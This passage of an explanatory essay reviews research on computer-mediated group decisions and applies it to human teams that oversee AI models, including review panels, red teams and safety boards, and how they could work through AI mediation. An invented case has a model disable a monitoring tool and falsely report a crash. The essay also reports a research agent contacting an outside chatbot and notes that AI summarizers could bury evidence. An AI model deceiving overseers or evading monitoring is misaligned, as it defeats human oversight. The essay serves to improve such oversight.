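# What Research on Computer-Mediated Group Decisions Says About Human Oversight Teams That Work Through AI

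## What is a computer-mediated group, and where does AI enter human oversight?

Computer-mediated communication is communication between people through networked computers. The term covers chat, which people read as it arrives, and email, which they may read days later. Many writers also include audio and video calls, but in the experiments that founded the field, the term almost always meant typed text. A computer-mediated group is a group that works together through these channels. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and information-systems researchers have compared these groups with groups that meet in person to learn who speaks up, how much people defer to rank, whether members end up agreeing, and whether they make good decisions.

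Those findings are now relevant to the people who oversee AI systems. Groups do much of this work, including panels that review a model before release, teams that try to make it misbehave, and committees of a company's board. Such a group can put a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) between its members, so that they read one another's views partly through its summaries and drafts. Nobody designed the older experiments to study this, and most of them used small groups of strangers on artificial tasks. Applying their results to an oversight team is therefore always an inference, and some of these inferences go well beyond what the experiments tested.

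A group decision support system carries messages, as a plain chat window does, but it also structures the meeting. It may let all members type at once, hide their names, keep a running list of the options and count the votes. Experiments on such systems were scarce until the mid-1980s, when research programmes at Minnesota, Arizona and the New Jersey Institute of Technology got under way. By mid-1998, researchers had published about 200 controlled experiments in 230 articles, according to Fjermestad and Hiltz's *An assessment of group support systems experimental research*. Fjermestad and Hiltz analysed 1,582 hypotheses from this work, each pairing a factor the experimenters varied with an outcome they measured. With that many pairings, a reader can probably find a study in which computers helped a group and another in which they hurt it, so it helps to check what the researchers varied and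 measured in each one.

### How the standard experiment works

Researchers recruit volunteers, often students, and form them into small groups. They randomly assign some groups to talk in person and others to talk through computers, and give every group the same task. In many designs, members privately write down their opinions before and after the discussion so that researchers can measure how far it moved them. The researchers then compare the average result for groups that met in person with the average for groups that used computers. Random assignment matters because groups that choose their own medium also differ in other ways. For example, a team that settles its disputes by email may already get along badly.

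In a typical experiment, reported in *Computer-Mediated Communication for Intellectual Teamwork*, 67 groups of three MBA students completed two writing projects by computer only, by computer and telephone, or face to face. The researchers handed out questionnaires and scored the finished projects. The experiment had 201 participants but only 67 independent observations, because members of a group influence each other. An even split would put about 22 groups in each condition, and a difference between media has to be fairly large to show up in a sample of that size. *Information Sharing in Face-to-Face, Teleconferencing, and Electronic Chat Groups* compared the three media in its title and measured decision quality, decision time and mental workload.

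This kind of control makes experiments less realistic. The members usually have no history with each other and nothing at stake once the session ends. In *Case and field studies of group support systems*, Fjermestad and Hiltz (2000) found much more favourable results in organizations that used the software for real work than in the laboratory. Field studies seldom assign the medium at random, though, so part of the difference may come from which organizations adopted the software and kept using it.

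### What the field measures

Studies of these groups often measure five outcomes, and a group can score high on one and low on another. Decision quality is how good the group's choice is by an outside standard, such as a known correct answer or a ranking by experts. Agreement is how close the members' views are at the end. Time is how long they took. Equality of participation is how evenly the members shared the talking, which researchers usually measure by counting words or messages. They measure satisfaction with a questionnaire.

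A group can agree quickly, share the talking evenly, feel satisfied and still be wrong. Summaries of the research sometimes fail to separate these outcomes from decision quality. In their field review, for example, Fjermestad and Hiltz counted effectiveness, efficiency, consensus, usability and satisfaction all as measures of performance. For a team that judges whether an AI system is safe, decision quality matters most, and efficiency, consensus, usability and satisfaction matter mostly for how they affect it.

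Whether anyone can measure decision quality depends on the task. In a 1993 article, Hollingshead, McGrath and O'Connor drew the usual distinction between intellective tasks, where the group must choose the correct answer (as in a logic puzzle), and judgement tasks, where it chooses the answer it prefers (as in dividing a budget). University of Oregon's *Computer-mediated communication, compared to face-to-face* reproduces a shortened version of their table. The table rates typed text as good for generating ideas, marginal for intellective tasks and poor for judgement tasks, on the ground that text lacks cues such as facial expressions and tone of voice. These ratings are predictions of how well a medium should suit a task, not measured results.

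A decision to release an AI model involves both fact and judgement. Whether the model switched off a safety check during a test is a matter of fact, but whether that is bad enough to hold the model back is a judgement about acceptable risk. The panel will find out if a model it approves goes on to cause harm, but if it holds a model back, nobody learns what that model would have done. No one can mark a release decision immediately, as an experimenter can mark a puzzle.

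### Three kinds of oversight team

An oversight team is a group of people who jointly judge whether an AI system, or something it has done, is acceptable. Review panels, red teams and safety boards are all examples, though some work more directly with the evidence than others.

A review panel takes up one case and decides it or recommends a decision. The smallest such panel in law has two members. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 14*, an organization that uses remote biometric identification (software that recognizes people at a distance, for example by their faces) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators explained in a recital, reprinted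 by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that they made the rule because of the consequences of an incorrect match. They also allowed both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027, following a July 2026 amendment to the Act.

The word "separately" in that rule means that two judgements are required. If two people first discuss the match, or both read the same AI-written note about it, they may provide something closer to a single judgement.

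OpenAI's review is more elaborate. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment (when staff use it in their ordinary work) and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The report adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and that it makes the final decision when staff disagree over whether to publish an incident. OpenAI's earlier *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two reports this group reads. One covers whether the model's capabilities cross a risk threshold, and the other covers the design of the safeguards and the evidence that they work. The group then assesses the remaining risk and recommends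 to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

A red team looks for ways to make the system fail or misbehave and reports its findings, although someone on the team has to judge which ones are worth reporting. More than 70 outside experts red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). Seventy people can hardly deliberate in one conversation, so someone or something must condense their work before anyone can decide on it.

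A safety board supervises the people who decide, and it depends heavily on what they write up. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House that by 31 December they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the administration's AI accord, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline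 for finishing their work.

News reports and company posts of this kind mostly cover mandates, deadlines and reporting lines. They contain little about how the members deliberate, including the things experimenters have varied: whether members meet or write, who speaks first, and whether anyone records a private view before the discussion starts.

### Five reviewers and a troubling test

An invented case will make the later findings easier to apply. Five reviewers must decide whether a model that a company's staff already use may go out to the public. They can approve it, approve it with restrictions, or hold it back. The chair is a senior manager. With the chair sit a security engineer, a lawyer, an assessor from an outside organization and a junior evaluator from the testing team. (The outsider has real counterparts: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026,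 names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.)

All five have read the same safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such documents as a goal the company has yet to reach. After the safety case for this model was complete, the junior evaluator saw the model switch off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 runs and then report that the tool had crashed. This finding is not in the safety case. The other four don't know about it and lean towards approval.

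Suppose also that the right decision, given everything the five know between them, is to hold the model until someone can explain the three runs. The panel will reach that decision only if the evaluator mentions the runs, preferably before the others have made up their minds, and the others treat them as evidence rather than a glitch. Psychologists study a purer version of this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that each member holds alone.

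### Five roles for a language model

Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decision-making and sorted the models' jobs into 17 roles. Many of those jobs, such as labelling data, have little to do with how a group reaches a verdict. Five roles matter more for the panel, though they only roughly match the paper's categories.

| Role | What the model does for the five reviewers | Who reads its output | Nearest category in Chappidi and colleagues |
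|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Condenses the test reports or the discussion so far | Everyone | Consensus generator |
| Drafting aid | Words a reviewer's comment or the panel's verdict | Its author, then everyone | Communicator |
| Facilitator | Follows the discussion and prompts the members | Everyone | Decision scaffolder |
| Private adviser | Answers one reviewer's questions | That reviewer | Second opinion |
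| Counter-arguer | Argues against the option the panel favours | Everyone | Counterargument, minority opinion |

In AI mediation, a language model summarizes, rewords, prompts or drafts what group members read from one another. A summarizer could give the three runs a paragraph, half a line or nothing. If that difference changes what the panel decides, the summarizer has steered the decision, whether or not anyone intended it. A drafting aid changes the wording before a message is sent. An evaluator might type "the model lied about the crash," and the others might read "some anomalous runs merit follow-up."

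An AI facilitator intervenes in how the discussion runs but isn't asked to decide. It might ask each reviewer in turn for evidence missing from the safety case. That could prompt reviewers to mention the three runs, even if the facilitator had no information about them.

A private adviser writes to only one member of the group, so the others can't see and challenge its mistakes as they could with a shared assistant. If all five reviewers privately consult the same model, they may repeat the same mistake in what appear to be five independent opinions, which is a case of correlated error. Designers also have to decide whether to give the model the reviewer's own view before asking it for a second opinion. Chappidi and colleagues warn that a model given that view may produce a slanted answer that falsely confirms it.

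In one system in the review, the model acted as a counter-arguer and could argue against the group's majority or another AI's recommendation. In another, the model reworded and presented messages that people had given it, to amplify under-represented views. Revoicing is when a model posts such a message as its own, so that nobody can tell who said it. The junior evaluator might welcome that, but the panel would then hear about the runs from a source it cannot question about them.

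### What the public record contains

According to 日本時事新聞's account of the November document, OpenAI uses AI extensively in oversight. Groups of the company's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the closed environment where it trains new ones. After release, AI agents and human reviewers together look for users who misuse the models. On 20 September 2026, monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research agent had sent questions to an outside chatbot. A person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. In each case, AI tests, watches or flags, and people receive the result. The account mentions no model that summarizes for the Safety Advisory Group, drafts its recommendations or advises its members.

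Such models do not appear in the reports on the six companies' pledges either. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of the system they oversee, but it has no rule about a second AI that they might use to oversee the first. Reviewers may still paste a safety case into a chatbot without anyone reporting it publicly.

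Research on these roles is concentrated in other fields. Of the 113 papers that Chappidi and colleagues reviewed, 29 are on medicine and 8 are on recommender systems, the next largest group. They list 19 papers in which a model explains its own prediction, 11 with a consensus generator and 8 with a counter-arguer. Only two papers study a model that supports a minority opinion, which is the help the junior evaluator would need.

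## Do groups decide better or worse when they communicate through computers?

Strangers who type to one another for an hour usually take longer to decide than strangers who talk, and on average they decide slightly worse. Much of this disadvantage seems to disappear when groups have better software, more time or a shared history, though researchers have documented that improvement far less thoroughly than the disadvantage itself. They have seldom studied either effect in groups whose work resembles safety review.

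### The Carnegie-Mellon experiments

Much of this research goes back to three experiments at Carnegie-Mellon University that Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire (1984) described in *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication*. The researchers gave choice-dilemma problems to groups of three students who had already used the university's computer network. In these problems, a fictional person must choose between a safe option and a riskier one that would pay more, such as a secure job and a job at a new firm that may fail. The group must agree on the lowest odds of success at which the person should take the risk.

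In the first experiment, each group decided once face to face, once on computers with names attached to the messages, and once on computers without names. At the computers, members sat apart and used a program called Converse, which split the screen so everyone's messages could appear at the same time. The researchers recorded how long each group took, how evenly remarks were spread among members, how often members swore at or insulted each other, and how far the group's choice moved from its members' initial opinions.

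Groups on computers took longer to agree and exchanged fewer remarks in the time they had. Slow typing was only part of the reason. When the researchers asked people to type out remarks from the face-to-face discussions, the typing didn't take long enough to explain the whole delay. Nor had the groups drifted off the subject: they kept to the decision as closely as the groups that talked. One member still tended to dominate, but less than in person. Members also made more hostile remarks on computers, and their choices moved further from where they had begun. (In pilot sessions the researchers had already seen people shout at their terminals, and groups refuse to decide until one member gave in.)

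These experiments don't measure decision quality, because a choice dilemma has no right answer. They show that groups on computers chose differently, but not whether they chose worse. A later experiment with business managers and university administrators comes closest to a finding about quality. Preliminary analyses suggested that the managers were less effective at covering all the issues when they used computers.

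The second experiment tested whether the trouble came from everyone typing at once. Vitaly Dubrovsky, a colleague, wrote a program that let only one person type at a time and made the others signal to interrupt. People disliked it, and it did not reliably bring order to the discussion. These groups differed from face-to-face groups about as much as the groups in the first experiment had. The third experiment added electronic mail, which gives people time to think before they answer. The researchers expected calmer discussions and choices close to those made in person, but they found much the same pattern, with somewhat fewer hostile remarks than in live chat.

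Kiesler and colleagues considered three explanations. First, coordination might be harder, because without nods and murmurs people can't tell whether anyone has understood them, so everyone works harder to get a point across. That would account for the delay and the even participation, but it explains the hostility and the shifts in choice only if people also became frustrated. Second, the groups might lack leadership, since a dominant member or chair has less control over a typed discussion and the group may ignore its usual norms. Third, people might experience depersonalization, in which they attend to the text, lose sight of the reader, and so write more impulsively. The researchers thought depersonalization fitted the results, but said their data gave no evidence for choosing among the three.

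That admission matters because each explanation suggests a different remedy. If coordination is the problem, the software should show who has read and accepted each point. If leadership is the problem, the group needs a stronger chair. If people forget their readers, meeting in person first might help. The turn-taking experiment is evidence against only the simplest coordination explanation, that people get in each other's way.

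The same article describes a case from outside the laboratory, in which scattered groups of scientists used electronic mail for a year to design a common version of the programming language Lisp. They discussed some 232 issues and settled about 150 before any of the scientists met in person. Someone could usually resolve a technical question by sending round a solution. Questions of style, such as programming conventions, led to angry exchanges that the groups had to settle through a mediator or face to face. This is only one project, but it suggests that a review panel could settle questions of fact by email more easily than questions of judgement.

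### Why the reviews of the research disagree

Meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies, have reached conflicting conclusions. McLeod's 1992 meta-analysis found that group support systems (a broader name for group decision support systems and related software) improved decision quality. Fjermestad and Hiltz (1998), in *Analysis of the effects of mode of communication on group decision making*, concluded from 100 experiments that the software improved decision quality, depth of analysis and equality of participation. Fjermestad (2004), in *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, reached the same conclusions from 145 experiments. But Baltes, Dickson and colleagues (2002), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making*, found that groups on computers were less effective, slower and less satisfied than groups that met in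 person.

Fjermestad's comparisons with face-to-face groups only weakly support the paper's favourable verdict on the software. Only 29.2% of them favoured the software, and the most common result was no difference. Face-to-face groups agreed more, finished sooner and rated the quality of their own work more highly. Fjermestad reports that the software improved satisfaction over "manual methods", but also that satisfaction was no different from that of face-to-face groups. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless they rest on different comparisons.

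Counting results in this way can also mislead, because small experiments often miss real effects and are then counted as "no difference". *Computer-Mediated Communication for Intellectual Teamwork*, a group-writing experiment with MBA students, found no effect of the medium on the scores of the finished projects. But an experiment of that size would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only a little more than a third of the time. A long list of such results could mean that the medium has no effect, or that it has a moderate effect that most of the experiments were too small to detect.

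The unfavourable findings vary with group size, anonymity and time limits. According to RAND's survey of the literature, *Virtual Versus Face-to-Face Collaboration*, Baltes and colleagues found that computer-mediated groups can take 4 to 10 times as long to decide as face-to-face groups, with the widest gap in large or anonymous groups. Members were less satisfied when they were anonymous, had limited time or belonged to a large group. Even if anonymity makes members more candid, it therefore also slows decisions and lowers satisfaction.

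Nearly every reviewer finds that people participate more equally when they hold discussions through computers. All six studies of participation in McLeod's meta-analysis pointed that way, as did 10 of the 14 that Hollingshead and McGrath reviewed in 1995 (the other four found no difference). According to the RAND survey, the reason in almost every case was that people contributed less. Suppose the chair of the review panel makes 40 remarks in person and the junior evaluator makes 5. On a screen, the chair makes 15 and the evaluator still makes 5. The evaluator's share of their combined remarks rises from 11% to 25%, although the evaluator has said no more than before. Equal participation is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the panel discussed the three troubling runs.

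*The impact of virtuality on team effectiveness in organizational and non-organizational teams* (Purvanova and Kenda, 2022) gives the best figures on the size of the loss. It combines 182 samples of teams, 109 of them from laboratories and classrooms. It covers virtual teams in general, which may use telephone and video as well as text, so the figures do not isolate the effect of typing. Among the laboratory and classroom teams, working virtually had a correlation of −0.13 with accuracy, across 35 samples and 2,286 teams (correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship). With equal numbers of virtual and in-person teams, that is roughly equivalent to 44% of the virtual teams and 56% of the in-person teams scoring above the overall midpoint. This is a real disadvantage, but many virtual teams would still outscore many in-person teams.

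### Structured software and plain chat

The reviewers may disagree largely because they studied different things. *Group support system* can mean software that structures the meeting, while *computer-mediated communication* can mean a plain chat window. *The effects of electronic meetings on group processes and outcomes* had already separated decision support from communication support and compared the findings for each. If structure is what helps, reviewers who study mostly structured tools should report gains, and those who study mostly typed conversation should report losses.

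In *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis*, Dennis and Wixom (2001) divided group support software into level 1 tools, which help members exchange information, and level 2 tools, which are designed to help them make a decision. Groups made better decisions with level 2 tools than with level 1 tools. The level made no difference to how many ideas they produced, so level 2 tools seem to help more with choosing among options than with thinking them up. Groups also made better decisions, and liked the process more, when someone facilitated it.

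Their findings on group size also fit this explanation. Baltes and colleagues found that communicating by computer slowed large groups the most and lowered their satisfaction the most. Dennis and Wixom found that, with group support systems, larger groups took less time and were more satisfied. A likely reason is that everyone in a ten-person chat has to read and untangle the others' messages, whereas software that collects ten contributions at once and sorts them can save the group from waiting for each speaker. Neither meta-analysis directly tested whether this is the reason.

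Some of the evidence doesn't fit well with a simple rule that structured tools help and ordinary messages hurt. Dubrovsky's turn-taking program added structure and helped nobody, so the kind of structure must matter. Controlling who may type is different from helping a group compare its options. Fjermestad's more detailed results don't fit the rule well either. In decision rooms, where members sit together and use the software during a meeting, 39.6% of the comparisons on generating ideas favoured the software. Among groups that communicated at different times, as people do by email, 46.4% of the comparisons on decisions did, although some of those groups may have had structured tools as well.

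Location also complicates the comparison. People in a decision room can look at one another and talk while they use the software, whereas people chatting from separate offices have only the chat. Dennis and Wixom found lower decision quality in virtual teams even within research on group support systems. Their results also come from comparing different experiments. Researchers who supplied level 2 tools may have given their groups different tasks or more training, and a meta-analysis can't fully remove such differences. A cleaner test would randomly assign separated groups to use either a chat window alone or the same chat with decision tools, then score both on a task with a known answer.

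Structure probably explains a good part of the disagreement, and distance explains some of the rest. A review panel that discusses a safety case in an ordinary office chat channel is using level 1 software, however modern the channel is. Listing the three possible verdicts, attaching the evidence to each and collecting every member's vote would move the panel towards level 2. The research gives some reason to expect that this change would improve decisions, but very little reason to expect that the chat channel alone would.

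### Groups that stay together

In most of these experiments, groups met only once. Hollingshead, McGrath and O'Connor followed groups for several weeks in their 1993 study and found that the computer groups' early disadvantage faded. According to University of Oregon course notes, newly formed face-to-face groups did better on a task with a correct answer, but in later weeks both kinds of group did about equally well on another such task. Part of that change may have come from the difference between the tasks. Face-to-face groups kept an advantage on one of the negotiation tasks.

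McGrath and colleagues thought groups improved because members got used to the medium and learned to work around its limits. Walther (1995), in *Relational Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication*, argued that the difference between typing and talking is one of "rate, not capability". Text conveys information about people through what they write and how they write it, but more slowly than speech does. Computer-mediated groups can take about four times as long to exchange the same number of messages. An experiment that gives both kinds of group the same half-hour may therefore be comparing face-to-face groups that are well into their discussion with computer-mediated groups that have just started.

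In his own test, Walther put 96 undergraduates who did not know each other into 32 groups of three. Half the groups met in a classroom three times over five weeks. The other half used a conferencing system in which members could read and post whenever they liked. Each group had to agree on three recommendations to the university, including one on whether students should have to own a computer. Trained observers watched videotapes of the meetings or read transcripts of the typed discussions, and rated how the members treated one another.

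Observers rated the text groups warmer than the classroom groups from the beginning. This mostly did not fit Walther's theory, which predicted that text groups would start out cooler and catch up. The text groups' average affection rating was 3.51 in the first discussion and 3.43 in the last, compared with 3.37 and 3.20 for the classroom groups. Text groups were more domineering at first, but later ratings showed no significant difference, and the two kinds of group did not differ on trust at any point. Walther suggested that people who could post at their convenience had time to chat about clubs and nightlife, while those in the classroom wanted to finish and leave. The videotapes may also have captured bored or irritated body language that earlier researchers, working from transcripts, had missed.

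The experiment is good evidence that communicating by text doesn't inevitably make a group cold. It provides little evidence about how well the groups decided, because the observers rated their tone and nobody scored their recommendations.

Purvanova and Kenda offer broader evidence on outcomes. They sorted teams by how long the members had worked together. The table gives the correlation between working virtually and four kinds of result. Negative numbers mean that teams that worked more virtually did worse.

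| Outcome | 25 minutes to 3 hours | 10 days to 4 months | 6 months to 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results (earnings, accuracy, process improvements) | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Ratings of the team's performance | −0.19 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cohesion and trust | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| Members' satisfaction and relationships | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.04 |

The disadvantage in results and rated performance disappears in teams that lasted weeks. Cohesion and satisfaction seem to recover more slowly. None of the correlations in the right-hand column differs reliably from zero, so the small positive ones are not evidence that virtual teams do better in the long run.

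Team duration is confounded with other factors, so we can't conclude that time solves the problem. For the results in the top row, the short-lived teams came almost entirely from laboratories, the middle group came largely from classrooms, where students worked for a grade, and the long-lived teams were employees. Higher stakes could therefore explain the results as much as longer acquaintance. Field studies may also miss struggling virtual teams, because organizations may call them back to the office.

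An oversight team would most want evidence about accuracy, but only three of the samples from organizations measured it. Their combined correlation was 0.05, which did not differ significantly from the −0.13 in laboratory and classroom teams. The claim that organizations suffer no loss rests mainly on measures such as earnings and performance ratings.

It is also unclear whether members need to know each other or need practice in working together. The RAND survey describes a 2003 study by Harrison and colleagues in which teams with strong existing ties worked faster and produced better work than teams without them, until the members of the other teams got to know each other. But Kiesler and colleagues had found that using a computer affected friends and strangers similarly. Perhaps friendship helps a team in any medium but doesn't make typed discussion easier. If so, colleagues who work on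 the same corridor but have never settled a hard case in writing may still find it difficult.

### Grant panels by telephone

Grant review panels resemble oversight teams more closely than groups of students do. Their members are experts who read long technical documents, disagree about merit and risk, and make recommendations with real consequences. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* (Gallo, Carpenter and Glisson, 2013) compares in-person and telephone panels in one American funding programme. The panels met in person in 2009 and 2010 and by telephone in 2011 and 2012, and reviewed 1,604 applications over the four years.

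The rest of the procedure hardly changed. Each panel had 7 to 12 experts and, in recent years, at least one member with direct experience of the disease. Before the meeting, at least two reviewers wrote critiques of each application and scored it. They then presented their views, the whole panel discussed them, and every member submitted a score separately.

On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, average scores were 2.4 and 2.5 in the two years of face-to-face meetings and 2.3 in both years of teleconferences. Only the differences from 2010 were statistically significant. Members disagreed about equally in both settings. A measure of how consistently they rated the same application stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 throughout, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

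Discussions did get shorter when panels met by telephone. Panels spent an average of 29 minutes on each application in person in 2010, then 19 and 22 minutes by telephone. They had averaged only 23 minutes in person in 2009, but each panel had far more applications to review that year (28). Discussions were even shorter in two small video trials, at 15 and 17 minutes. Gallo and colleagues suggest that people who have travelled to a hotel for a day or two have more opportunity for side conversations. They found no link between the length of discussion and the scores.

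Side conversations could matter more for a safety panel. The junior evaluator's three runs are not in the safety case, so they are unlikely to come up while a presenter goes through it. They might come up in the ten minutes that a panel loses when it meets by telephone. The grant study did not test whether a panel would find a missing fact.

The similar scores are also limited evidence because no application went before both kinds of panel. Two panels can have the same average and spread of scores but rank different applications at the top, which matters because the programme funded only about 5 to 10% of the full applications each year. Consistent scores also don't show that the members were right, since they all heard the same presentations before scoring and may have agreed partly because the same two colleagues had persuaded them. Finally, the comparison is between two pairs of years,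 and the application process was not the same every year. In 2010 and 2012, for example, the programme screened out some proposals before inviting full applications.

Reviewers noticed little harm from meeting by telephone. In 2012 they rated the fairness and thoroughness of discussion at 4.5 out of 5, the same as in a 2008 survey on face-to-face meetings. They gave the telephone format 4.0 for achieving a thorough review, in light of their past experience of meeting in person, though 19% of those surveyed skipped that question. The organization that ran the panels also employed the researchers and conducted the surveys.

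Later work has not settled the matter. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer* summarizes several studies and finds little conclusive evidence that face-to-face panels deserve their reputation as the gold standard. In person, Pier and colleagues noted slightly more efficient use of reviewers' time, and Venkatraman found more participation and more valuable contributions. Carpenter and colleagues found small but statistically significant differences in the effect of discussion, and thought that people on the telephone might be slightly less engaged. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* is more positive and calls virtual panels a good alternative. It also reports that virtual meetings did not significantly shorten discussion, although Gallo and colleagues found significantly shorter discussions in both teleconference years than in 2010.

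Engagement may depend as much on a member's role as on the medium. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) reports that most surveyed reviewers thought well of their last panel, but some complained that members without an assigned application took little part. A safety panel that asks two people to present the case and three to listen could have the same problem, whether it meets in person or online.

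### A standing board and a panel convened once

A panel that meets once to judge one model has much in common with the laboratory groups. Its members may be strangers, they have a deadline, and they won't meet again to use what they learn about each other. The research gives the most reason to expect slow and somewhat worse decisions when such a panel can communicate only through typed chat. But unlike the students in the laboratory groups, the panel's members are experts with something at stake.

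The grant panels suggest that temporary groups can avoid this. They were not standing bodies, and about half their reviewers were new each year, yet moving them to the telephone changed their scores very little. Reviewers still spoke to each other and followed a fixed procedure, writing critiques beforehand and scoring separately at the end. A safety panel convened once could reasonably copy those features and meet by phone rather than by text chat. This is an inference from stable scores, and no one has shown that such a panel catches more unsafe models.

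A standing safety board can use text more freely, because its members can learn how each of them writes, what each one knows and what someone's silence usually means. On Walther's account, this depends on how much the members have exchanged, and a board that meets for two hours each quarter has spent only eight hours together after a year. Such a board may still resemble a new group, particularly if its members don't correspond between meetings. Its members could gain more experience together by practising on past cases with known outcomes, which would also give the board a rare chance to measure its accuracy.

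Both kinds of group should allow extra time because typing is slow. If a discussion that takes an hour in person takes four hours in text, a panel that books one hour for a chat has time for only about a quarter of it. The chair may think the meeting was efficient even though the junior evaluator was still waiting for a good moment to mention the three runs.

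## Does anonymity make reviewers more candid, and does candour improve the decision?

If the junior evaluator is reluctant to speak up because the chair plainly wants to approve the model, a longer meeting won't help. The usual technical remedy is to hide people's names. In laboratory groups, anonymity makes people more critical, at least when they share a room, but it doesn't improve their decisions. The experiments were short and the participants had little to fear, so anonymity might do more for someone whose career is at stake.

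### The designers' case for hiding names

Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, set out the reasoning behind anonymous decision software. Letting everyone type at once saves members from waiting to speak, whether or not the messages carry names. But groups also fall short of their potential because members worry about looking foolish, go along with the majority, defer to people of higher standing or leave the work to someone else. If members do these things because they influence one another, then weakening that influence through anonymity should improve the decision.

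Pinsonneault and Heppel (1997), in *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research*, found inconclusive evidence for the benefits that researchers expected from anonymity. Researchers expected people to fear disapproval less, and so to hold back less and judge ideas more honestly, which would help the group make better decisions.

Groups that use this software typically sit in a decision room, where their typed comments appear on a shared screen. Researchers attach names to the comments in some groups and leave them off in others. This isolates the effect of anonymity better than comparing the software with an ordinary meeting, because that comparison also changes the typing and the structure of the discussion.

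Early experiments supported the claim about candour. Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, in *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, found that anonymous members wrote more comments, were more critical and probing, and more often built on other people's ideas. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* (1990), Connolly, Jessup and Valacich planted a confederate who typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the most original solutions, but their solutions did not differ in average quality from those of the other groups.

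More ideas of the same average quality raise the chance that one is excellent, but the group benefits only if it picks that one. The review panel has just three verdicts to choose from, so it needs better reasons for choosing among them, and a count of ideas doesn't measure how good those reasons are.

### Twelve experiments combined

Postmes and Lea pooled 12 studies that varied anonymity within this kind of software, covering 332 groups and 1,432 participants. A positive correlation in the table means anonymous groups scored higher than named ones.

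| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with anonymity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 | Yes |
| All remarks | 9 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 | No |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 | No |
| Decision quality | 8 | −0.02 | No |
| Members' rating of the system's effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 | Yes |

These averages come from a fixed-effects analysis. Each study's result was turned into a correlation and put on a scale suited to averaging (Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]), and larger studies were given more weight. The method assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. If so, a statistic called Q should be close to the number of studies minus one. For decision quality, Q was 4.21 across eight studies, which is consistent with that assumption. For critical remarks, it was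 22.01 across six studies, which is far too high for chance, so the 0.51 is an average of effects that really differed from study to study.

The 95% confidence interval for decision quality runs from −0.14 to 0.12, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. A gain of 0.12 would be about as large as the loss in accuracy that Purvanova and Kenda found when laboratory and classroom teams worked virtually.

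If group decision support systems do help groups decide, as some of the reviews concluded, anonymity is probably not the reason. Postmes and Lea suggest that the benefit comes from members typing at the same time or from the structure that the software imposes. The explanation based on structure fits Dennis and Wixom's finding that tools for choosing among options help more than tools for exchanging messages.

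Anonymity's effect on criticism depended on whether members could see or had met one another. When either was true, anonymity had a correlation of 0.68 with critical remarks. When neither was true, the correlation was only 0.19, which Postmes and Lea treat as no effect. In an experiment by Jessup and Tansik, anonymity made members more critical when they sat together and less critical when they sat apart.

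This counts against the designers' theory, because people who are completely hidden have the least to fear and should be the most outspoken. Postmes and Lea suspect that people in the same room were irritated by exchanging unsigned messages and said so. None of the studies recorded what the criticism was about, so some of it may have been about the software. Three studies measured both criticism and how effective groups thought the system was. Groups that criticized more rated the system as less effective, with a correlation of −0.97, but three studies can't establish much.

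Counting critical remarks is therefore a poor way to measure the candour a safety panel needs, because a complaint about the chat window would count as much as a report that the model had switched off its monitor.

The sessions generally lasted no more than 30 or 40 minutes, and the groups existed only for the experiment. Students who criticized a stranger's idea risked only brief awkwardness, so anonymity had little fear to remove. The junior evaluator may have to work under the chair for years, so these experiments could easily understate how much anonymity would help the evaluator. The sessions may also have been too short for a group to take in a criticism and change its mind.

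Anonymity could also be less useful when group members have known each other longer. Postmes and Lea point out that the search for agreement, which designers treated as a fault, makes members more willing to work to carry out a decision. Such effects matter more in a group that has worked together before and will do so again than in one that breaks up after 40 minutes.

### How anonymity can strengthen a group's hold

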